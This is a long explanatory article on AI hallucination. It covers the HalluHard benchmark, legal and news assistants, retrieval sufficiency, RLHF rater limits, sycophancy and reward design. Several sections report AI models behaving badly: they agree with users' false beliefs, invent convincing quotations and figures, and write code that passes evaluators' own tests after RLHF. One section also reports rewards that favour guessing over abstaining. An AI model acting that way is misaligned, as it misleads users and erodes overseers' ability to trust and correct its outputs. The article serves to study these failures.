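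Companies produced most of these figures for their own models. The same applies to Google's FACTS suite, where search tools also helped. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* notes that Google created the benchmark and a Google model leads it, though the developers used outside data and kept some questions private.

### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues published HalluHard in February 2026 to test longer answers on less familiar material. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. One legal question concerns a mechanic on trial for assault, who had told a witness the night before that he was going to visit his mother in a city 1,000 miles away. The model has to work out whether the witness may testify to this. Half the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations, and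 half from papers with 5 to 30.

A second language model plays the user. It reads the conversation so far and asks two follow-up questions, which makes three turns in all. Each question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with citations in the text. A judge built from another language model and a search engine then checks the answers:

1. It extracts individual claims, each with the reference that is supposed to support it.
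2. It searches for the reference and fetches full documents, typically up to two web pages and one PDF in each round of searching, for at most five rounds.
3. It selects the passages closest to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the reference exists with the right details, and whether its content supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

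To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of the three non-coding fields and sampled five claims from each answer, or up to 1,500 claims per field. The hallucination rate in those fields is the share of sampled claims that failed. In coding, where models seldom cite sources, it is the share of answers that contain at least one invention, such as an instruction to install "pandas-pro", a package that doesn't exist.

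The judge is a retrieval system and can make the same mistakes as the models it grades. To see how often it did, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The judge agreed with them on 97.0% of decisions about references and 87.9% of decisions about content. An older automatic checker, which reads only the short extracts on a search results page, agreed with them on 81.8% of decisions about content. Because the judge disagreed with the students on about 12% of decisions about content, small differences between models may not be real. That rate is too low to account for the main results.

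| HalluHard hallucination rate, % | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Fan and colleagues tested only two models with search, which halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by almost a third for GPT-5.2-thinking. They left out Google's Gemini because their judge couldn't open the links that its search tool returned. The rates without search are high, but they can count true claims as hallucinations, because a claim fails if its cited source doesn't support it. For example, a model hallucinates by this measure if it gives a correct medical recommendation but attributes it to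 the wrong guideline. That error would still mislead someone checking where the fact came from, though it would do less harm than a wrong dose.

In two of the eight comparisons, the hallucination rate was higher with search. It rose from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases, and from 25.7% to 29.0% for Opus 4.5 on coding. These increases may be due to chance. If every claim or answer is treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 percentage points for the legal result and 2.6 for the coding result. The true uncertainty is larger because errors tend to cluster within conversations. The legal result also depends on how long the model reasons before answering. Without search, GPT-5.2's legal rate was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

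Search can help in both law and coding. With it, Opus 4.5 improved on legal cases and GPT-5.2-thinking halved its error rate on coding. But models without search already made far fewer errors in these two fields than in research and medicine, so there was less to correct. In law, the difficulty is often applying a rule to the facts, and finding a page that states the rule doesn't solve that.

Errors also carried over between turns. In the fields that required citations, error rates rose as the conversation went on, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later. A model's earlier answers are part of its input, so it can use its own mistakes as a source. In coding, error rates fell over the conversation, apparently because users tend to start with a broad request and then narrow it to a particular function or bug.

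### Real sources that don't support the claim

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues reported two kinds of failure separately. In a reference failure, the cited work doesn't exist or its details are wrong. In a content failure, the text of the cited work doesn't support the claim. With search, Opus 4.5's reference failures fell from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, and its content failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2-thinking's reference failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but its content failures fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%.

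The two counts overlap because a claim that cites a nonexistent work is also unsupported. Subtracting the reference failures from the overall hallucination rate leaves the claims that cite a correct reference but go beyond what it contains.

| Per 100 claims, research questions | Wrong reference | Correct reference, unsupported claim | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 16.0 |
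| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1 | 47.2 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 47.4 |

For GPT-5.2-thinking, nearly all of the improvement from search came from fewer wrong references. With or without search, 46 or 47 in 100 claims had a correct reference that did not support them. Search increased the number of correct references, so the share that failed to support the claim fell from about two-thirds to about half. A user who checked only that the cited papers existed would have found little wrong with the answers written with search, although about half of their claims lacked support.

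A model can get a paper's title right more easily than its contents. The title appears in search results and in every bibliography that cites the paper, so a model can correct a false reference without opening any document. Details of the paper's method may appear only once, deep in the full text. To report them accurately, the model has to open the paper, find the passage and claim only what it supports. Fan and colleagues cite a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation was correct, but SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time. Models writing code similarly invented functions more often than whole packages.

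Some of these failures come from the tools. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they retrieved, although the judge could. A model that has seen only a title and a short extract must either keep its claim vague or fill in the rest from memory. Claude Opus 4.5's better result may reflect easier sources as well as more careful reading. It cited more encyclopedia pages, which it could read in full, while GPT more often cited research papers.

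A search tool that opened PDFs would probably remove some content failures, and Fan and colleagues expect more computing time and more faithful reading to help too. They are less hopeful about obscure facts, because new ones keep appearing.

### Newer models

Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 date from late 2025, and OpenAI's documents for the newer GPT-6 Astra use other measures of hallucination. For the system card, OpenAI ran Astra on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged error, with the largest gains at the fastest settings. OpenAI chose these conversations because earlier models had failed on them, so the results can't show how often Astra errs in ordinary use. This selection may also make any new model look more reliable than earlier ones,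 since even an equally unreliable model would make some of its mistakes on other conversations.

The launch post also lists an "internal hallucination benchmark", on which Astra scored 4.2% and Sol 12.2%. The benchmark seems to count false claims about what the model can do, since the post elsewhere describes a test on which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its capabilities. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), OpenAI changed the figures to 2% and 9.4% within hours of publication and later revised them again. The company told Fortune that its corrections gave "our best estimate of available model performance". Whatever the correct figures are, how accurately a model describes its own abilities is a poor guide to how accurately it will describe a court ruling.

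### Legal research tools and news assistants

Products built around search show similar weaknesses. In a 2024 test published the following year, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale put about 200 questions to legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. These tools search large legal databases before answering, and LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of questions and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool on 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database.

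A promise about linked citations covers only reference failures. The link can lead to a real case that courts no longer follow. Lexis+ AI, for example, described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although the US Supreme Court had overturned it in 2022. The Westlaw tool attributed a statement to the federal bankruptcy rules that they don't contain. The researchers also asked why Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the ruling that legalized same-sex marriage, although she had joined the majority. Thomson Reuters's other tool, Ask Practical Law AI, answered as if she had dissented and added more false details.

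The systems rank differently by the rate of correct answers. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of questions accurately, GPT-4 49%, and Westlaw 42%. Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI, 17%, but was accurate only about a fifth of the time because most of its answers were incomplete or refusals. Retrieval from a good database reduced false answers in all three products, but only Lexis+ AI gave more correct answers than GPT-4 did without retrieval. All of these systems are now more than two years old, so the comparison is more useful than the rates.

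In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, assessed about 3,000 answers in 14 languages, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most common fault, with serious problems in 31% of answers, such as a missing citation or a link that didn't support the statement. Major accuracy problems appeared in 20%, and some answers had both. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

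Some of the accuracy problems were out-of-date facts rather than inventions. Several assistants still named Francis as pope after his death in April 2025, although any current news page would have corrected them. The study didn't test the assistants without search, so it can't show how much search helped. Its "significant problems" also include missing context and confusing opinion with fact. Even with web access, the assistants declined to answer only about 0.5% of the questions.

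### When the sources contain only part of the answer

A search that finds nothing useful should make a model more willing to say it doesn't know. Hailey Joren and colleagues, working with Google, tested this in a 2025 paper on what they call sufficient context. Retrieved text is sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definite answer to the question. For the railway station, a page giving the opening date is sufficient, but a page that describes the station's architecture and says the line came "in the early 1870s" is not, even if it looks relevant. Sufficiency depends only on the question and the text, so a system can assess it without knowing the right answer. When Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro assess sufficiency, it matched human labels 93% of the time.

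Large models such as GPT-4o usually answered correctly when the retrieved text was sufficient, but when it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Gemma, a smaller Google model, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no retrieved text and 66.1% with insufficient text. Irrelevant or partial pages made it less likely to abstain.

Fan and colleagues saw something similar in models answering from memory. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, they asked about real but obscure artworks and papers, and about invented ones. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to guess about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure work appears in the training text just enough to encourage an answer, but not enough for the model to get it right. Retrieved pages that mention the subject but omit the fact may have the same effect.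 That would fit the evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name switched off the model's default refusal.

Joren and colleagues found that models often answer correctly even when the retrieved text is insufficient, because partial text can help a model recall what it learned in training or supply a missing link. Blocking every answer based on insufficient text would be a simple safeguard, but it would lose these correct answers. Instead, they combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to predict whether an answer would be right, and had the system abstain when the prediction fell below a threshold. Among the questions the system still answered, the share of correct answers rose by a modest 2% to 10%. The user still has to choose how many answers to give up for that gain.

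Instructions can make a larger difference when the task is simple. Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* describes a September 2026 test in which models had to extract specific facts from web pages. The publisher, a marketplace for services that AI agents sell to one another, made 42 pairs of pages that differed in one row. One page in each pair contained the answer and the other omitted it, but both contained a decoy, such as an old price marked "Was $493.00" when the task asked for the current price. Across 16 models, the models filled in 70.7% of the missing facts anyway. Adding a sentence that told them to leave missing fields empty and not to guess reduced that share to 20.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol's invented answers fell from 30 in 36 cases to 6, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 14 to 1.

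This was a small test with one run per model. The rates cover only pages where the fact was missing, so they don't show whether the instruction also made models omit facts that were present. But the models received the same pages with and without the instruction. In most of these cases, they could evidently detect that the fact was missing, yet they supplied one anyway when they weren't given the instruction.

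## Training on people's judgements

In the September 2026 test using web pages with missing facts, adding one sentence to the prompt prevented most of the fabrications. Few users write such a sentence, so developers try to make this caution the default during post-training. One of their main tools is human feedback, and the standard version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

RLHF can teach a model to be truthful only as far as raters can recognise true answers and prefer them to false ones. When raters can't tell which answer is true, or prefer a false one, the model learns from whatever else guided their choice.

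### From comparisons to a trained model

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the method into three steps, which developers repeat or run side by side:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, r. In a common version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer B to answer A is 1/(1 + e^−(r_B − r_A)), so equal scores mean an even chance. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices as closely as possible.
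3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise the average score. A penalty usually discourages it from drifting too far from the original model.

Developers often begin with demonstrations, which are answers people write for the model to imitate. Later, a reward model trained on raters' judgements scores the model's answers in place of the raters, because training produces too many answers for people to read. A rater's mistake can therefore affect many answers that no person sees.

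### A rater who cannot check the date

Suppose a model has not reliably learned that a railway station opened in 1871, and a rater compares two of its answers about the date. In answer A, the model puts the opening in the early 1870s and adds that it isn't sure of the exact date. In answer B, it gives the date as 14 May 1868. The rater has a couple of minutes and no local history to consult, and picks B, the false answer, because it reads as if the writer had looked up the date.

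One rater choosing an exact but wrong date over a hedged answer has little effect on the reward model. But suppose that, across thousands of questions about obscure facts, raters choose the exact answer over the hedged one 70% of the time. The reward model receives the texts and the choices, but no label showing that a date is wrong. To fit the choices, it has to learn to score exact answers to questions of this kind higher than hedged ones by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

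The third step can then make the model write the preferred answer more often. If β is the weight of the penalty for drifting, ideal training multiplies the odds of B against A by e^(0.85/β). Suppose the model originally wrote the exact answer 20% of the time. After training, it writes it about 37% of the time with β at 1 and about 88% of the time with β at 0.25, although raters preferred such answers only 70% of the time.

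When raters know the subject, the same calculation gives the true answer a higher score. If 95% of them reject an answer that names Lyon as the capital of France, the gap is about 2.9 in favour of the right answer. But models rarely get that question wrong after pretraining, so the signal is strongest where there are few errors to correct.

A rater who has the local history will prefer A, but the reward model doesn't have that book when it scores answers about other stations. At best it learns that exact dates for obscure stations are often wrong and that an honest hedge deserves a higher score. Accurate feedback on obscure facts can therefore teach a model when to abstain, but it doesn't supply the opening dates of the other stations.

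### InstructGPT and GPT-4

The early evidence that human feedback reduces hallucination comes mainly from OpenAI. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on demonstrations and comparisons from about 40 contractors to produce InstructGPT. They measured how often each model made things up on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a supplied text, where the answer should contain only information from that text. GPT-3 did so in 41% of its outputs and InstructGPT in 21%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

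OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT separated the effect of the demonstrations from that of the comparisons. (Its figure for invented content by the final model is slightly lower than the paper's.)

| | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | Demonstrations and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content, closed-domain tasks (lower is better) | 41% | 8% | 17% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22% | 21% | 41% |

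On closed-domain tasks, training on demonstrations produced the whole reduction in hallucination, and training on comparisons then reversed part of it. A plausible reason is that people stick to the text when they write a summary but can easily miss an added detail when they compare two finished ones. On TruthfulQA, the gain came from the comparisons. Raters may find it easier to recognise a well-known myth than a small addition to a long document, though the figures alone don't establish this.

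For GPT-4, released in 2023, OpenAI aimed the feedback at hallucinations more directly. It collected ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged an answer as untrue and gathered new comparisons on them. For closed-domain tasks, it had GPT-4 find and correct hallucinations in its own answers, producing more training pairs without a human rater. OpenAI reported that the finished model scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 at avoiding open-domain hallucinations and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones. These gains reflect both the feedback and GPT-4's much greater capability before any feedback. The TruthfulQA results separate the two effects better. Base GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and most of its lead appeared after post-training.

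Post-training also damaged GPT-4's calibration. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, OpenAI compared the probability the model gave each answer with how often that answer was right. The average gap rose from 0.7 percentage points before post-training to 7.4 after it. These were the model's internal probabilities, not confidence it stated in words. The station example suggests how such damage can arise. Pretraining rewards probabilities that match the training text, while the third step of RLHF rewards high scores. A model can therefore learn to write an exact date 88% of the time because raters like exact dates, even though that date is not 88% likely to be right.

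### When raters prefer agreement

A rater may also recognise the true answer and still prefer another. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of truth. It can cause a model to hallucinate by repeating a user's false belief, for example when a user wrongly insists that the station opened in 1868 and the model confirms it.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues looked for the source of sycophancy in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which people compared pairs of answers. They described each pair by 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the rater chose. Truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs and biases both made an answer more likely to be chosen, and agreement was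 consistently among the most predictive features. In a separate test built on common misconceptions, both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written answer that endorsed the misconception over one that corrected it.

People can also rate an answer highly when it harms them. Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would have reinforced its sycophancy.

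In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model praised almost any idea, including harmful ones. The company admitted that it had relied too heavily on users' immediate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to Vladimir Gubailovsky's article in the Russian magazine TechInsider, *AI models no longer make up references, but flatter more and more* (2026). Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that problems with a model's personality and behaviour should be "launch blocking".

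However, agreement is often correct, and a rater is right to prefer an answer that confirms a true claim. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, separated these cases from agreement with false claims. They had a language model label the users' claims in three public sets of human comparisons as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. The model matched the majority verdict of human labellers on 92% of 299 test items. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

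| Margin in favour of the more agreeable answer, percentage points | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is modest overall, and ties were the most common result in all three datasets. For factual claims, the preference is larger when the user is right than when the facts are in dispute. The exception is Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two anonymous answers to their own prompts. Its voters favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral claims. Raters for Community Alignment, who came from five countries and took part in a study of diverse values, slightly preferred answers that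 pushed back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference depends on who the raters are, what they see and what they are asked to do, and is therefore not a general human taste for flattery.

A weak preference in the data can have a large effect on the model. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer won 28.4% of all comparisons and lost 19.8%. With β at 0.25, the formula from the station example would turn those odds into a roughly fourfold increase in the agreeable answer's likelihood relative to the other. Even when people choose well, a reward model may learn to reward agreement rather than truth if most of the claims in its data are true.

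Sycophancy in a finished product is weak evidence about how its human raters behaved, because it can also come from other sources. Developers often have a language model do the rating, following written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with criteria that stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness, and compared it with versions whose criteria played those values down. Stressing them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. Even without more training, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models.

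### More convincing wrong answers

Training could also make false answers harder for people to detect. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) with two small models, one for questions about long passages and one for programming. They chose tasks with known answers so they could compare what people approved with what was correct.

For the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general votes in Chatbot Arena. They recruited 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. Each reader saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. Readers earned $3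 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. Few people can read that much in three minutes, so the readers had to rely partly on the argument.

For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they simulated one. In a pilot, evaluators had typically written two or three simple tests, so the training reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise.

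| | Change in approval, points | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar judgements | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simulated reward | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase is not due to a different mix of questions. In the first row, evaluators choosing between two options did worse than chance.

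The evaluators hadn't become careless. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. In each setting, at least 71% of the evaluators had higher error rates. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. These models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

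The model also invented evidence before training, but people could often see that it was irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the evidence it invented fitted the argument. When asked about redirecting funds to open-access journals, the untrained model argued loosely about publishers' savings. The trained model produced what looked like quotations with precise economic figures, and an evaluator cited those figures as the reason for agreeing. The trained model also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. In programming, it wrote code that was hard to follow but passed evaluators' own tests.

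This can happen without any intention to deceive, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring text more likely, whatever the reason for the score. Wen and colleagues tested a detector based on the model's internal activity. A detector of this type had almost perfectly recognised bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, but on Wen and colleagues' own models the method did little better than chance.

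The experiment is a limited guide to current products because its models had 7 billion parameters, each was trained for a single task, and the programming reward only simulated human ratings. Developers today combine human ratings with other signals, including rewards based on checked facts. The reading results are the more direct evidence and show that ordinary ratings can produce this effect without anyone intending it.

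### Weaknesses that faded and one that grew

Many well-known findings about hallucination and sycophancy describe models that few people still use. On 2 November 2026, *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) reported how 50 widely cited findings had held up. The two Stanford researchers reran the tests on 20 models that eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend in the strength of each effect by release date. They called a finding expired if the trend had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less by September 2026. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

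Some findings about hallucination are out of date, including those on how often models invent references. In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works cited by its GPT-3.5 version did not exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, though some other models still do. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on the study, Turner (2026) describes the rate for the best current models as at or near zero.

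That result is narrower than it sounds, because Queen and Zou list hallucinations in specialised fields and invented software packages as weakened rather than expired. A reference that exists may also fail to support the claim attached to it, which was the more common fault in HalluHard. Older invented references are also still in circulation. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 hallucinated citations. Preprint servers and journals had caught only a fraction of them.

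Gubailovsky's headline is that models flatter more and more, but the study supports this for only one kind of sycophancy, praise that follows the user's preference, as when a model is warmer about a poem because the user likes it. The finding that models abandon a correct answer when the user objects no longer holds. In all, six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception no longer hold. Abandoning a correct answer is the more dangerous of the two behaviors for factual accuracy, because it replaces a true statement with a false one.

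Other tests don't show a steady rise either. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and reinforced delusions less, though still at a substantial level. The study also found that one model completely reversed its behaviour when tested two months apart through the same developer interface. A single company decision can cause such a swing, and a trend line across developers would hide it.

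Queen and Zou's comparison can't show whether human feedback caused either trend. Newer models differ from older ones in size, training text, tools and post-training methods, and Queen and Zou order them only by release date. Fewer invented references might reflect better knowledge, more training to abstain, or rewards based on fact-checking. Warmer praise might come from human ratings, automated raters that score empathy, or a deliberate choice of personality. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train copies of the same base model with different feedback and keep everything else the same.

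### Better conditions for raters

Giving raters more time is the simplest remedy and should help with some mistakes. Casper and colleagues note that companies often pay raters per item, which encourages them to hurry, and that some raters pass the work to a chatbot. They class the resulting mistakes as fixable within the method, but treat the difficulty of the task itself as a fundamental limit. They cite a 2022 study by William Saunders and colleagues in which people with unlimited time still missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. In the reading experiment, the people whose judgements trained the first reward model also had no time limit, yet the resulting model misled evaluators who had one.

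Expert raters can recognise errors that others miss, but their expertise is narrow. A railway historian may know the stations in one county but not those in the next. The programming evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study all had relevant experience, yet they still accepted almost half of the wrong programs after the model's training. The study didn't compare more and less skilled evaluators, so it doesn't show how much greater expertise would have helped.

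Giving raters the sources makes their task easier, because they only have to decide whether a passage supports a claim. WebGPT and GopherCite were both trained on the judgements of raters who could read the quoted evidence. But the readers in the three-minute test also had the source in front of them, and selective quotation still misled them. Raters also need enough time to use the source. The two students who checked claims for HalluHard needed about five minutes per claim. At that pace, checking an essay with 40 claims takes more than three hours, and comparing two such essays takes most of a working day. Developers could check at most a small part of their data this way.

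They can also change which comparisons they collect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and balancing the data so that it includes enough cases where the user is wrong and the better answer says so. For the station, this would mean adding pairs where a checked source shows that the hedged answer is right and the exact one is wrong. The reward model could then no longer fit the data by always favouring exact answers.

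Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting raters' feedback according to what the raters believed they saw, without correcting their mistakes. They start from a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes stopped between the camera and the ball, and raters watching the video gave it credit for a grasp. Standard training treats that approval as a reward for what the hand actually did. A developer who knows that the raters believed they saw a grasp can treat it as a reward for grasping instead.

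In the theory, a rater values certain features of an outcome, and the outcome's true worth is the sum of each feature's strength times its value to the rater. The rater's feedback uses the same values but the strengths that the rater believes to be present. For the station, let the features be correctness, worth C, and exactness, worth E. The rater is 80% confident in the exact date and scores it 10. The rater is 60% confident in the hedged answer, which has no exactness, and scores it 6. A developer who knew these beliefs could write:

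- 0.8 × C + E = 10
- 0.6 × C = 6

The solution is C = 10 and E = 2, so this rater cares far more about truth than about exactness, even though the false answer scored higher. With the correct strengths, the false date is worth 2 and the true hedged answer is worth 10, so the true answer now ranks higher.

The method fails when the rater's beliefs don't vary enough. If every answer shown were an exact date that the rater believed with 80% confidence, the developer would have only the first equation, and many pairs of values would satisfy it. Lang and Forré prove when the beliefs are enough to determine the values, and show that an approximate model of the beliefs can sometimes replace an exact one. They suggest building the approximate model from the internal representations of a large AI model. Their work is theoretical, and they didn't test this on real raters.

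In the station example, even a perfect account of the rater's beliefs would not be enough, because the last step used the fact that the exact date was false, and the rater didn't know that. The developer can learn from belief modelling that the rater wants the true date, but needs another source to learn that it is 1871.

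## Training on rewards that check the facts

If a developer has a reliable record that the station opened in 1871, software can compare a model's answer of "1868" with the record and set the reward. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The training works much as it does in RLHF, but the reward depends on whether the answer passes a check rather than on a rater's opinion.

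The simplest method is to compare the model's answer with an answer key. Software looks for an exact match, or a second language model checks whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. In mathematics and programming, a program can test whether two formulas are equal or run the model's code. For open questions without a key, developers can use a search-based fact-checker that checks each claim in an answer, much as HalluHard's judge does. Answer keys are the most reliable of these checks, but they cover the fewest questions.

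The check runs only during training. On questions about other stations, this training helps mainly by teaching the model when to answer and when to abstain, as accurate human feedback does.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 10% chance of being right, a guess scores 0.1 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing still scores higher when the chance is only 1%. Ordinary test scoring also rewards guessing, but it influences developers, whereas a training reward changes the model directly.

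The effect is easy to see in group relative policy optimization, a common training method. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Suppose the model writes 20 answers, abstaining in ten and guessing in ten, and one guess is right.

| | Number of answers | Reward minus average, if only right answers earn 1 | Reward minus average, if wrong answers also cost 1 |
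|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +0.95 | +1.4 |
| Wrong | 9 | −0.05 | −0.6 |
| Abstained | 10 | −0.05 | +0.4 |

Under the usual reward, an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer. The ten guesses average +0.05 because one of them is right, so training moves the model towards guessing. If a wrong answer loses a point, the guesses average −0.4 and training moves the model towards abstaining. With rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold scoring rule with a one-point penalty sets the same cutoff.

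### Problems with no answer

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the usual reward's effect on abstention. They trained four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. On a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models also abstained less often after training.

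*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in larger models. It compared long answers from DeepSeek-R1, which had gone through extensive training of this kind, with those from DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without the long reasoning. On average, a fact-checker could support 44.7% of R1's claims and 55.0% of V3's. Chen and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code neglected factual accuracy, though the comparison can't show that this caused the difference.

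Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. They made these by having another model, o3-mini, remove or blur a necessary detail in solvable problems. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the task is to find the erased number from the average of the rest. Without "starting from 1", many answers are possible. A model trained in the usual way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37, while one trained on the mixture gave "I don't know" as its answer.

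| Usual training → with 10% unanswerable problems | Declined, unanswerable word problems | Declined, unanswerable factual questions | Average accuracy, five mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 53% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 53% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 34% → 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 49% → 47% |

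For the three larger models, the change removed nearly 80 false answers per 100 unanswerable word problems and 2 to 4 right answers per 100 solvable ones. The smallest model needed a mixture with 30% unanswerable problems before it learned to abstain reliably. At 50%, accuracy fell more, by about 10 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

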